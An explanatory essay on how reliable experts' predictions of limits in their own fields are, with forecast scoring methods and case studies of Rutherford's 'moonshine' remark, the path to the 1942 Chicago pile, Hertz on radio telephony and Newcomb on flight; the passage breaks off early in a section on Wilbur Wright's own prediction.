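# The reliability of researchers' predictions about the practical limits of their own field

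## What a prediction of a limit says, and how it can be scored

A prediction of a limit is a claim that something cannot be done, or will not be done for a long time. Scientists and engineers often make such predictions about their own fields. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". Some machine learning researchers now tell reporters that progress is about to stall, or that some ability is out of reach. Outsiders pay attention to these predictions because they can rarely check the reasoning themselves.

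The best-known opinion on the matter is the science writer Arthur C. Clarke's first law. As NASA (2013) prints it, the law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Clarke supported it with cases such as the astronomer Simon Newcomb's "proof" that flight was impossible. But "very probably" is a claim about frequency, which can't be estimated from cases chosen because they went wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same habit in the debate over long-range forecasting, where believers list old forecasts that look prescient and doubters list old forecasts that failed badly.

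We need to be clear about what a researcher claimed before we can judge how often researchers are right when they predict a limit in their own field, what separates the predictions that hold from the ones that fail, and how far a listener should change their mind on hearing one. Statisticians measure the last of these with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a statement is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

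### Five readings of "it can't be done"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot be the case, all true on some reading but for different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built planes that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out. Five readings matter for statements about technology.

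1. It is contrary to physical law. New equipment is no help here. The statement is false only if the speaker has the law wrong, or has applied it to a case it does not cover.
2. It is impossible by known methods, meaning the techniques and equipment available when the speaker makes the statement. This is a claim about the present, so a later invention does not make it false.
3. It is possible but uneconomic. Somebody could do it, at a price nobody will pay. Whether that is true depends on what the alternatives cost as well as on the technique.
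4. It will not happen before some date. The calendar settles this one.
5. "I see no way to do it." Strictly, this is a report on the speaker's own thinking.

The fifth reading is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher who sees no way to reach a goal may have no evidence against it, whereas the detective who clears Fred has evidence that excludes him. In a 1962 chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke attributed many bad negative predictions to "failures of nerve", where the basic facts were available but the scientist would not accept what they implied. The chapter itself is about failure of imagination, where the decisive facts are still undiscovered. A scientist can sincerely say "I see no way" in either case.

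An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. In 2000, growers extract a blue dye from a rare flower and sell it at 50 dollars a gram. A chemist with thirty years' experience of plant dyes says, "You can't make that in a factory." In 2006, another laboratory finds a new catalyst and makes the dye without the flower, at a cost of 4,000 dollars a gram. In 2014, a better process cuts the cost to 30 dollars a gram, and a factory opens.

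| Reading of the chemist's sentence | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary to physical law | False, already in 2000 | The flower makes the dye by ordinary chemistry |
| Impossible by known methods | True in 2000 | The catalyst was unknown until 2006 |
| Possible but uneconomic | True from 2006 to 2014, then false | The cost fell from 4,000 dollars a gram to 30 |
| Not before 2010 | True | The factory opened in 2014 |
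| Not before 2020 | False | The same |
| "I see no way" | True, if the chemist was sincere | Nothing that happened later bears on it |

The philosopher Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, explained why verdicts like these do not contradict each other. On his account, calling something possible means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. Lewis could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, given the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but he could not once the facts included his never having learned the language. Either answer is fine as long as the speaker does not switch between them. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that the account fails if "compatible" means logically compatible, since speaking Finnish without ever having learned it involves no contradiction. The objection also applies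 to technology, since the list of methods known in 2000 did not contradict the existence of a dye factory, even though it included no way to build one.

A speaker and listener may interpret the same prediction differently. The chemist means that no known method works, but an investor takes this to mean that no factory will open for decades. The second claim follows from the first only if we also assume that nobody will find a new method in the meantime. That assumption may have good support (say, forty laboratories have tried every plausible route) or none. It concerns the pace of invention, and thirty years of work on dyes may or may not have taught the chemist much about that.

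### Turning a remark into a forecast

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date, with a rule for deciding whether it did, so that somebody can score it later. The chemist who said "you can't make that in a factory" could have said: "I give a 10% probability that before 1 January 2020 some company will sell a kilogram of this dye, made without the flower, for under 50 dollars a gram, going by the prices in the main trade register." This wording is clumsier but far more useful, because it can be checked against the register.

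The forecasting site Metaculus asks its question writers for this kind of precision. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* require an explicit date and advise defined terms, a published source for the outcome and a fallback in case the source disappears. They also borrow the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could say definitely if the event happened. The question "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" has trouble passing this test because nobody has settled how to tell one type of goal from another. The guidelines suggest replacing such a question with several narrower ones.

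Most old predictions would fail the test. Muehlhauser looked for forecasts of ten years or more to score, and concluded that there was little to learn from the record. Some were precise enough, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were vague, such as the 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which left unclear whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and the people who ran or funded even the best-known forecasting exercises seem never to have checked the results.

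People who word a bet carefully can end up disputing its outcome. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under 100 dollars. The parties still needed an arbiter because they had not precisely defined "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant".

Probabilities also have to be numbers, because people can take the same words to mean different odds. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at roughly 30% and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", which President Kennedy apparently took to mean better odds. A researcher who calls a result "unlikely" can be misunderstood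 in the same way.

### Calibration, base rates and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will occur. The political experts whom Philip Tetlock began to study in the 1980s were not well calibrated. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when the experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

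A single forecast provides very little evidence about calibration. If the chemist gave the factory a 10% chance of opening and it opened, the chemist could still be perfectly calibrated, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Twenty such forecasts on unrelated questions provide better evidence. On average, two of the events should happen. If six do, either 10% was too low or the chemist was unlucky, because six or more would happen in only about one in ninety sets of twenty if 10% were right.

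A base rate is how often a given kind of prediction has come true or a given kind of event has happened. It gives a forecaster a starting estimate before looking at the details of the case. Choosing the kind is difficult because a case can fit more than one. The chemist's problem fits both "plant dyes that chemists have tried to make artificially" and "laboratory processes that reached a factory within twenty years", and these could well have different rates.

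The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the modern form, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

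Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score for the US Weather Bureau, where the worry was that forecasters would play the system and write down something other than what they believed. The algebra shows why that does not pay. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

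The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. If the true chance is 10%, an honest forecaster, who says 10%, expects a score of 0.09. One who says "impossible" expects 0.10, and one who says 30% expects 0.13.

Brier's example compares a flat denial with a forecast of the base rate. It rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best to say 30% every time, which scores 0.21. (Brier added up the rain and no-rain columns, so his original figure is double, 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 2.) A forecaster who says every time that it will not rain is right on seven occasions out of ten but gets a worse score, 0.30.

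The score barely separates "very unlikely" from "practically impossible", a distinction that matters for predictions of limits. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 1.00. People can also score well by sticking to easy questions, as Muehlhauser points out, so a score is most informative when compared with someone else's on the same questions, or with the score of a simple baseline such as the continuation of a past trend.

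### Knowing a field and forecasting it

Knowing a subject well is not enough to predict it reliably. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman, known for exposing bad expert judgment, and Klein, known for admiring good expert judgment, found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice with feedback to learn them. Nurses on a ward for newborns can spot an infection before a blood test detects it. Stock pickers get plenty of practice, but prices offer few usable cues.

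Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that the same professional is good at one task and poor at another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. Similarly, a physicist who has seen hundreds of experiments succeed or fail may judge very well whether a new one will work, but have little practice at judging what the field will achieve in twenty years, because few careers are long enough to check many predictions of that kind.

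Tetlock's studies are the usual evidence that the gap is real. The experts in them made long-term political forecasts no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers did. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of Tetlock's book, reports that experts in demand were also more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. These forecasts were about politics and economics, so Tetlock's data cannot show whether physicists or computer scientists do as badly on their own subjects.

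Some people forecast well. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 questions about world events. The volunteers included a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer. Each year the winning team labelled the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters, a term that now covers anyone selected for an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the original superforecasters' answers were on average almost 30% more accurate than those of career intelligence staff. Mellers and colleagues found that their accuracy held up year after year, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. The behaviour that best predicted a forecaster's accuracy was revising estimates often.

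Most of those tournament questions, however, closed within one to six months, as Muehlhauser notes. Superforecasters have proved skill at short-range questions about world affairs, but the tournaments did not test whether they can predict what a laboratory will achieve in 2045.

### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Post-training then fits it for particular work, such as answering questions or writing code. Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing systems, and a milestone is a defined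 task with a datable first success by an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, so "scaling is over" could be true of pretraining and false of the models people use. The report also warns, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness in the real world. It is easy to check whether a model scored 90% on a benchmark by a given date, but a forecast that AI will do the job the benchmark imitates needs its own rule for deciding the outcome.

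## Judging a goal by the known methods: nuclear energy, 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford reviewed 25 years of research on splitting atoms at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. He ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where his staff had had two major successes the year before. James Chadwick had identified the neutron, a particle about as heavy as a proton but with no electric charge. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that fired protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, at lithium atoms and split some of their nuclei in two. Newspapers took this as the start of a new age. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes a claim in one of them, Reynolds's, that mankind's electrical power "may be multiplied 160 times".

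Rutherford replied to this sort of talk with the moonshine remark, but reports of what he said differ. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) uses the New York Times version, in which he applied the remark to people who say that we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Some of the first reports lacked that qualifier, and popular versions usually drop it. The London Times, quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011) on the physics blog Backreaction, reported that Rutherford called the proton method "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and then dismissed anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal Nature, gave only the phrase "the merest moonshine". According to a cable to New Zealand, printed in the Ashburton Guardian as *Splitting the Atom* (1933),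 experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The physicist A. S. Eve gave the broadest wording in his 1939 biography of Rutherford, that atomic energy had no commercial value and physicists were "not likely ever" to change that.

These are different predictions. The New York Times version says the goal was impossible by the methods known at the time, which was true. Eve's version, which was false, has no time limit and covers methods that nobody had yet invented.

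Rutherford's other statements support the narrow version. In April 1914 he told an American audience that the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's new novel did "not at present" look promising. That August he explained why in the New Zealand Herald interview *Radio Activity*. Nobody had found a way to change the rate at which radioactive substances release their energy, and extreme heat and cold had no apparent effect. In a broadcast lecture in autumn 1933, he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes", according to the Hokitika Guardian (1933). He usually limited the prediction to a particular method, but that qualification was easily lost when someone else shortened his statement.

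### The energy balance for protons and lithium

Physicists measure energies this small in electron volts. A proton gains one electron volt when a single volt accelerates it, and a million electron volts make one MeV. If $h$ is the share of protons that split a nucleus, $Q$ the energy that each split releases and $E$ the energy spent on accelerating each proton, then

$$\text{net energy per proton} = hQ - E.$$

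In a lecture in January 1936, summarised by Badash and colleagues, Rutherford gave figures for splitting lithium with protons. Each split nucleus released about 17 MeV, whether the proton's energy was 20,000 electron volts or a million, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus.

A hundred million protons at 20,000 electron volts each carry 2,000,000 MeV, and the single hit among them releases 17 MeV, so the experimenter puts in nearly 120,000 times as much energy as comes out. Even this overstates the return, because slow protons hit far less often than fast ones. To break even, $h$ would have to equal $E/Q$, or about one hit in 850 protons. Faster protons hit more often but take more energy to accelerate, and at a million electron volts one in 17 would have to hit to break even.

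The figure of 160 in Reynolds's may have come from the same numbers. Dividing 17 MeV by the energy of one proton, roughly 100,000 electron volts, gives a gain of about that size if we ignore all the protons that missed.

Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators at Berkeley, told reporters in 1933 that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". This was too hopeful, because the positive charge of a nucleus repels protons, and most of them lose their energy to the target's electrons before they get near a nucleus. Better aim does not solve either problem. Rutherford was right about the method he was judging. The Backreaction post compares the scheme to making antimatter at CERN and burning it as fuel.

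The calculation assumes, however, that the experimenter has to pay for every proton. Suppose instead that each reaction releases particles that set off more reactions, $k$ of them on average. Then one starting particle causes

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

reactions in all, as long as $k$ is below 1. Once $k$ reaches 1, only the supply of fuel limits the sum, and the cost of the first particle stops mattering. This is a chain reaction. A lithium nucleus struck by a proton breaks into two helium nuclei and releases no new protons, so $k$ is zero and Rutherford's sum is complete. Neutrons were a different matter, since they have no charge and can enter a nucleus without being pushed away. If some element absorbed one neutron and gave out two, $k$ could exceed 1. Nobody knew of such an element in 1933, but measurements on lithium could not show that there wasn't one.

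### Szilard's chain reaction without an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin when the Nazis took power, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper and was annoyed by it. He later recalled that he thought of a neutron chain reaction that autumn while crossing a street, though historians dispute the date. He also went to see Rutherford with a worse idea, in which helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei, restarting the cycle. Rutherford knew that each step rarely succeeded, and multiplying the two tiny hit rates would make $k$ practically zero. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office.

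A neutron chain reaction was sound in principle, but Szilard knew of no element that would sustain one. His first candidate was beryllium. According to the published atomic masses, a beryllium nucleus could break apart and release energy, so perhaps a neutron could trigger the breakup. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and knocking a neutron out of beryllium uses about 1.7 MeV.

Szilard's patent, filed in 1934 and completed in April 1935, shows how far he was from a reactor. It relies on clumps of two or four neutrons, which nobody had detected, and its main example is a chain in which carbon and beryllium exchange these clumps. An application from March 1934 had come closer. It described chains of ordinary neutrons and named uranium and thorium as examples of elements that could release energy, but Szilard removed that passage from the final text. He assigned the patent to the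 British Admiralty to keep it secret. He then tried and failed to raise £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one.

Physicists had good reasons to doubt Szilard. He was new to nuclear physics, the element he favoured did not work, and his scheme depended on a property that no substance was known to have. Szilard came to share their doubts, and in the last days of 1938, after indium had also failed, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. His critics had reason to doubt that he had a working method, but they had no evidence that a suitable element did not exist, and surveying the elements was a small task relative to what was at stake.

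In 1934, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau was asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction. He reportedly answered that it looked that way for charged particles, but that if somebody found a neutron reaction which released more neutrons, "one is all set". Landau knew no more than Rutherford about which elements might work, but his answer was better because he named the discovery that would overturn it, so listeners knew what to watch for.

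Most of the other predictions in Badash and colleagues' survey of the period did not do this. Albert Einstein also made the hit-rate argument, comparing the attempt to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. A Pittsburgh newspaper announced in December 1934 that he had "spiked" the hope of atomic energy. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, argued in 1928 that only the heaviest elements release energy when they break up, and that these make up less than 1% of matter. The measurements he relied on were good, but 1% of the rock that miners can reach is a great deal of fuel, and he left out the energy that light nuclei release when they fuse.

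Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, also doubted that nuclear energy would be usable, but he extrapolated from the direction of research. In January 1936 he considered what would happen if a particle hit a nucleus hard enough to blow it apart, and decided that this would not give usable power either. He thought the goal was getting "remoter" as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced. His prediction held for less than three years. H. C. Dickinson of the US National Bureau of Standards called atomic energy "possible, but unattainable practically" because accelerators were so inefficient. The report containing his prediction came out in January 1939, the month in which physicists learned of nuclear fission.

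### Fission, and what physicists made of it

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934 and almost certainly split it without noticing. The group mistook some of the new radioactive substances it found for elements heavier than uranium. Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained the mistake in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*. Physicists had "always assumed" that the products must lie close to the element they bombarded, because every known nuclear reaction chipped off only small fragments. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might break into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea.

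In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a neutron could make the nucleus stretch and split like a drop of liquid, and that each split should release about 200 MeV. When Bohr heard the explanation, he exclaimed that he and his colleagues had been fools not to see it.

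He was being hard on himself. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls the discovery "totally unexpected", unlike particles such as the neutrino that theorists predicted long before anyone found them. Still, some of the ignorance was avoidable. As Badash and colleagues point out, the known masses of the elements already showed that splitting heavy nuclei, or joining light ones, would turn mass into energy. Physicists knew this energy existed but had never seen a nucleus break in a way that would release a large amount of it.

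Some physicists went on making confident negative predictions after fission was discovered. When Robert Oppenheimer heard the news in Berkeley, he offered a proof that fission was impossible, but a few hours later he saw the signals on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs. Frisch did not at first consider whether fission released neutrons. When a colleague raised the question, he reasoned that uranium deposits would no longer exist if chain reactions were possible. But uranium in the ground is mixed with other minerals that absorb neutrons, so its survival is little evidence about whether purified uranium could sustain a chain reaction in a deliberately designed arrangement.

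Szilard, by now in New York, cabled London to cancel the withdrawal of his patent and began urging physicists to keep their results secret. Fermi, who had also moved there, answered "Nuts!" around 1 February 1939. Szilard later told the story in more detail. Fermi had said that there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons coming out and making a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that a patient whose doctor gave those odds of dying from pneumonia would get excited. (Rabi was no enthusiast. In 1933 he had agreed with Rutherford in the New York Herald Tribune.)

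A listener who heard Fermi call a chain reaction a "remote possibility" might have carried on as usual, but his estimate of 10% was plainly enough to justify an experiment. Although a chain reaction was later achieved, Fermi may have judged the evidence of early February fairly. Within about two months, teams in Paris and New York had measured between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct average is about 2.5, so a chain reaction keeps going if 40% of the neutrons cause another fission. Fermi changed his mind about secrecy in March, after experiments had detected neutrons.

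### Separating uranium, and the pile in Chicago

The next prediction of a limit was about engineering. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons, so they are almost identical chemically. In February 1939 Bohr worked out that slow neutrons were splitting only the uranium-235. A bomb would need nearly pure uranium-235, and in April he told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough of it was out of the question: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

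Bohr was roughly right about the scale of the work. The United States spent about two billion dollars and built a separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He had called the work impossible, but it was only uneconomic, and a world war changed what a government would pay. Two of his premises also proved wrong. Early estimates had suggested that a bomb might need tons of material, but in spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. Uranium-238 was also useful, because reactors could convert it into plutonium, which works in a bomb and which chemists can separate by ordinary means.

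People who believed in the project made the same kind of mistake. In January 1939 Szilard thought bombs were possible but that nuclear power would not pay for itself. The letter he drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt that August said a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane to carry. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the opposite mistake when he talked of nuclear electricity too cheap to meter.

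Fermi avoided having to separate uranium-235 by using natural uranium. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, so he used graphite to slow them down before the uranium-238 could absorb them. Impurities in ordinary graphite also absorb neutrons, so manufacturers had to make it purer than anyone had needed before. His team built dozens of experimental piles of graphite and uranium, first at Columbia University and then in Chicago. On 2 December 1942 one of them sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi then shut down. This was a little over nine years after the speech in Leicester and less than four after Fermi's own 10% estimate. The pile showed that people could control the release of nuclear energy, though reactors did not supply useful electricity until the 1950s. Reactors also produced enough neutrinos for physicists to detect them.

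### Did Rutherford believe what he said?

The historian John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, suggests that Rutherford's later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. If so, the moonshine remark was not an honest estimate. Rutherford would have denied the prospect whether or not it was real, so his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way.

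There is some evidence for this. In a public talk in 1916, Rutherford hoped that nobody would learn to release the energy until mankind could live in peace, a fear that Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes. At a party around 1930, he took aside Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and told him that work on nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey confirmed the story to a later writer, but it rests on one man's memory, and Badash and colleagues could not decide whether Rutherford had a real hunch or was just making conversation.

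A private letter suggests that Rutherford was not disguising his views. In January 1922 he told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry about atoms blowing up, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". (Frisch would use nearly the same argument in 1939.) "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he added. He wrote this ten years before the discovery of the neutron, so he could have changed his mind later. His public behaviour after 1932 is harder to reconcile with an attempt to postpone a nuclear weapon, because he told an audience where to look for one. In the 1936 lecture that gave the lithium figures, he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if only somebody could produce them in quantity with little energy.

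A more ordinary explanation accounts for nearly all of this. Rutherford thought that the known methods could not work, suspected that neutrons might do better, and disliked newspaper stories about boundless power. So the gap between his public and private statements comes mostly from emphasis, and from reporters who quoted "moonshine" but left out his conditions. Jenkin could be right that fear played a part, but the case for a deliberate policy is weak.

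### The people who expected it

Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity in Montreal, wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives waiting for a suitable detonator. He had good reason, because the energy given off by radioactive substances was already measurable. By 1915 he put it at nearly a million times what anyone had got from the same weight of matter by other means. Rutherford agreed about the energy in his 1904 textbook. But Soddy was convinced that somebody would learn to release it at will, while Rutherford kept pointing out that nobody knew how.

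Soddy had little more than hope to offer on how to release nuclear energy. He imagined speeding up natural radioactive decay, which is not how a reactor works. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) used a similar idea, with scientists who could make matter radioactive on demand. Wells dated that discovery to 1933, and Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced artificial radioactivity at the start of 1934. But he gave no argument for the date, and he placed his atomic war in 1956. The novel still influenced Szilard, who read it in 1932 and later gave it as the reason he wanted his patent kept secret.

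Many hopeful predictions from the same years did not come true. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps. By 1903 newspapers were calculating how far an ounce of it could drive a car. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected atomic energy only after people had travelled to the moon. Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, told the British Association in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive a liner across the Atlantic and back. His argument was at least as good as Soddy's, because he could calculate the energy from the masses. In 1934 Rutherford and two colleagues fused heavy hydrogen nuclei in Cambridge, again using more energy than they got back, and more than ninety years later no power station runs on fusion.

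## Limits calculated for the equipment of the day: radio, flight, neutrinos and chip-making

Rutherford's calculation was right for protons and lithium but did not apply to a chain reaction. Scientists and engineers in other fields have likewise put figures from the equipment they knew into a sound formula and treated the answer as a limit on what anyone could do. Such a prediction can fail even when the physics and arithmetic are correct, because someone may build equipment with different figures. Anyone judging the prediction needs to know which figures are fixed by nature and which only describe current practice.

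### Hertz and the telephone

In the late 1880s the German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced and detected what we now call radio waves, electromagnetic waves that James Clerk Maxwell's theory had predicted. Popular histories quote him as saying that they were "of no use whatsoever", but usually cite no letter, lecture or named witness, so the quotation is weak evidence of what he thought.

A letter Hertz wrote in December 1889 is better evidence. Heinrich Huber, an engineer in Munich, had asked about using radio waves for telephony, and Hertz replied that a telephone's vibrations were far too slow. A wave's length is its speed divided by its frequency. Radio waves travel at 300,000 kilometres a second, so at a thousand vibrations a second, a high figure for a telephone, each wave would be 300 kilometres long. Hertz focused his waves with mirrors, which have to be at least about as large as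 the waves. His own waves could be less than a metre long, so mirrors about two metres tall were enough. He wrote that Huber would need mirrors as large as a continent.

The sum is correct, but it assumes that the wave has to vibrate at the same rate as the voice. Radio engineers later got round this with a carrier, a fast, steady wave whose strength rises and falls with the sound. If the carrier has frequency $f_c$, the sound has frequency $f_a$, and $m$ is the depth of the variation, the transmitted signal is

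$$(1 + m\cos 2\pi f_a t)\cos 2\pi f_c t = \cos 2\pi f_c t + \tfrac{m}{2}\cos 2\pi (f_c + f_a)t + \tfrac{m}{2}\cos 2\pi (f_c - f_a)t.$$

With a carrier of a million vibrations a second and Hertz's tone of a thousand, the right-hand side has three waves, with frequencies of 999,000, 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 vibrations a second. All three are about 300 metres long, and there is no 300-kilometre wave.

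The mirrors turned out to be unnecessary too. Guglielmo Marconi used tall aerials and sent telegraph code, which only requires switching the waves on and off. Fahie (1901), in *A History of Wireless Telegraphy*, reported messages between a ship at Dover and a station near Harwich, more than 80 miles away. In December 1900 the engineer Reginald Fessenden sent speech by radio over about a mile, though with a lot of noise.

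Hertz died in 1894 and saw none of this. His reply to Huber is still correct for the scheme it described, in which telephone currents go into the air at their own frequency. It would be wrong only as a judgment on wireless communication in general, which Huber had not asked for.

### Newcomb's flying machine

One of Clarke's examples was Simon Newcomb's "proof" that flight was impossible, which Newcomb meant to apply to flight in general. Newcomb was an astronomer, so he is a weak example of an expert misjudging his own field, but he explained his reasoning in full, and it is better than its reputation suggests.

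In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb compared two flying machines, identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension. The larger machine has eight times the volume and weight but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, that it would be the work of a watchmaker, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Flying animals seemed to support this, since most are insects and none is larger than the condor. He wrote that a machine that could carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force".

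Newcomb returned to the subject in an essay that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. He later reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. Alexander Graham Bell had by then replied to him that a builder could change the design as the machine grew, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb conceded that this was "quite true" and that his law applied only to machines built "on the same model throughout". He still ended the essay by calling the case against long-distance flight with known materials, machines and forces as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be.

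The law about weight and area is true. Its effect on flight depends on the formula for lift,

$$\text{lift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the wing area and $C$ a number that depends on the shape and angle of the wing. If weight grows as the cube of the length and area as the square, a machine can make up the difference by flying faster, and the speed only has to grow as the square root of the length. Suppose a watchmaker's machine is 5 centimetres across and flies at one metre a second. The Wrights' aircraft of 1905 had a span of 40 feet, about 240 times as much. Enlarged to that size on the same model, the toy would have to fly between 15 and 16 times as fast, or about 16 metres a second. The Wrights reported an airspeed of about a kilometre a minute, which is 17.

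Newcomb wrote in the 1903 essay that speed adds lift, but he imagined speeds of several hundred feet a second and asked how the pilot could ever stop. At the Wrights' 55 feet a second, stopping was a much smaller problem. In letters to the French journal L'Aérophile, the brothers wrote that they had no difficulty landing and that the machine flew repeatedly without repair, according to the English summary in Early French Flight's *Wilbur Wright (in France)* (2017).

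Newcomb's demand for a new metal also assumed that stiffness had to come from the material. He wanted a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Its density could be up to two and a half times that of water, slightly less than aluminium's, so the main obstacle was stiffness, which no sheet of that size and thickness has by itself. The Wrights got stiffness from the structure instead, by stretching cloth over a wooden frame and bracing two wings against each other with struts and wires.

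Suitable engines were also closer than he thought. The Wrights told L'Aérophile that it was "quite wrong" to say that the lack of light motors had prevented flight. They wrote that a well-designed aeroplane could carry 30 kilograms per horsepower at the speed of a bird, and that motors from fifty years earlier would have served. A visitor reported that their 1905 machine weighed 925 pounds and had an engine of 12 to 15 horsepower, which works out to between 28 and 35 kilograms per horsepower. The claim about fifty-year-old motors is harder to accept, because nobody flew with one. But the Wrights' own engine was heavy for its power, and they said that twice the weight would have caused no difficulty.

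*The Limits of Flight* (The Dominion, 1908) reports that Newcomb still doubted the future of flying in September 1908. A few years later, Scientific American quoted his "demonstration" in *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, published just after Atwood had flown between the two cities.

### Wilbur Wright's own prediction

The Wrights had encountered Newcomb's problem as children. In an article from The Century Co. (1908), they recalled building larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and being astonished that the larger ones flew worse. They did not yet know that a machine twice the size would need eight times the power, and they eventually gave up and went back to kites.

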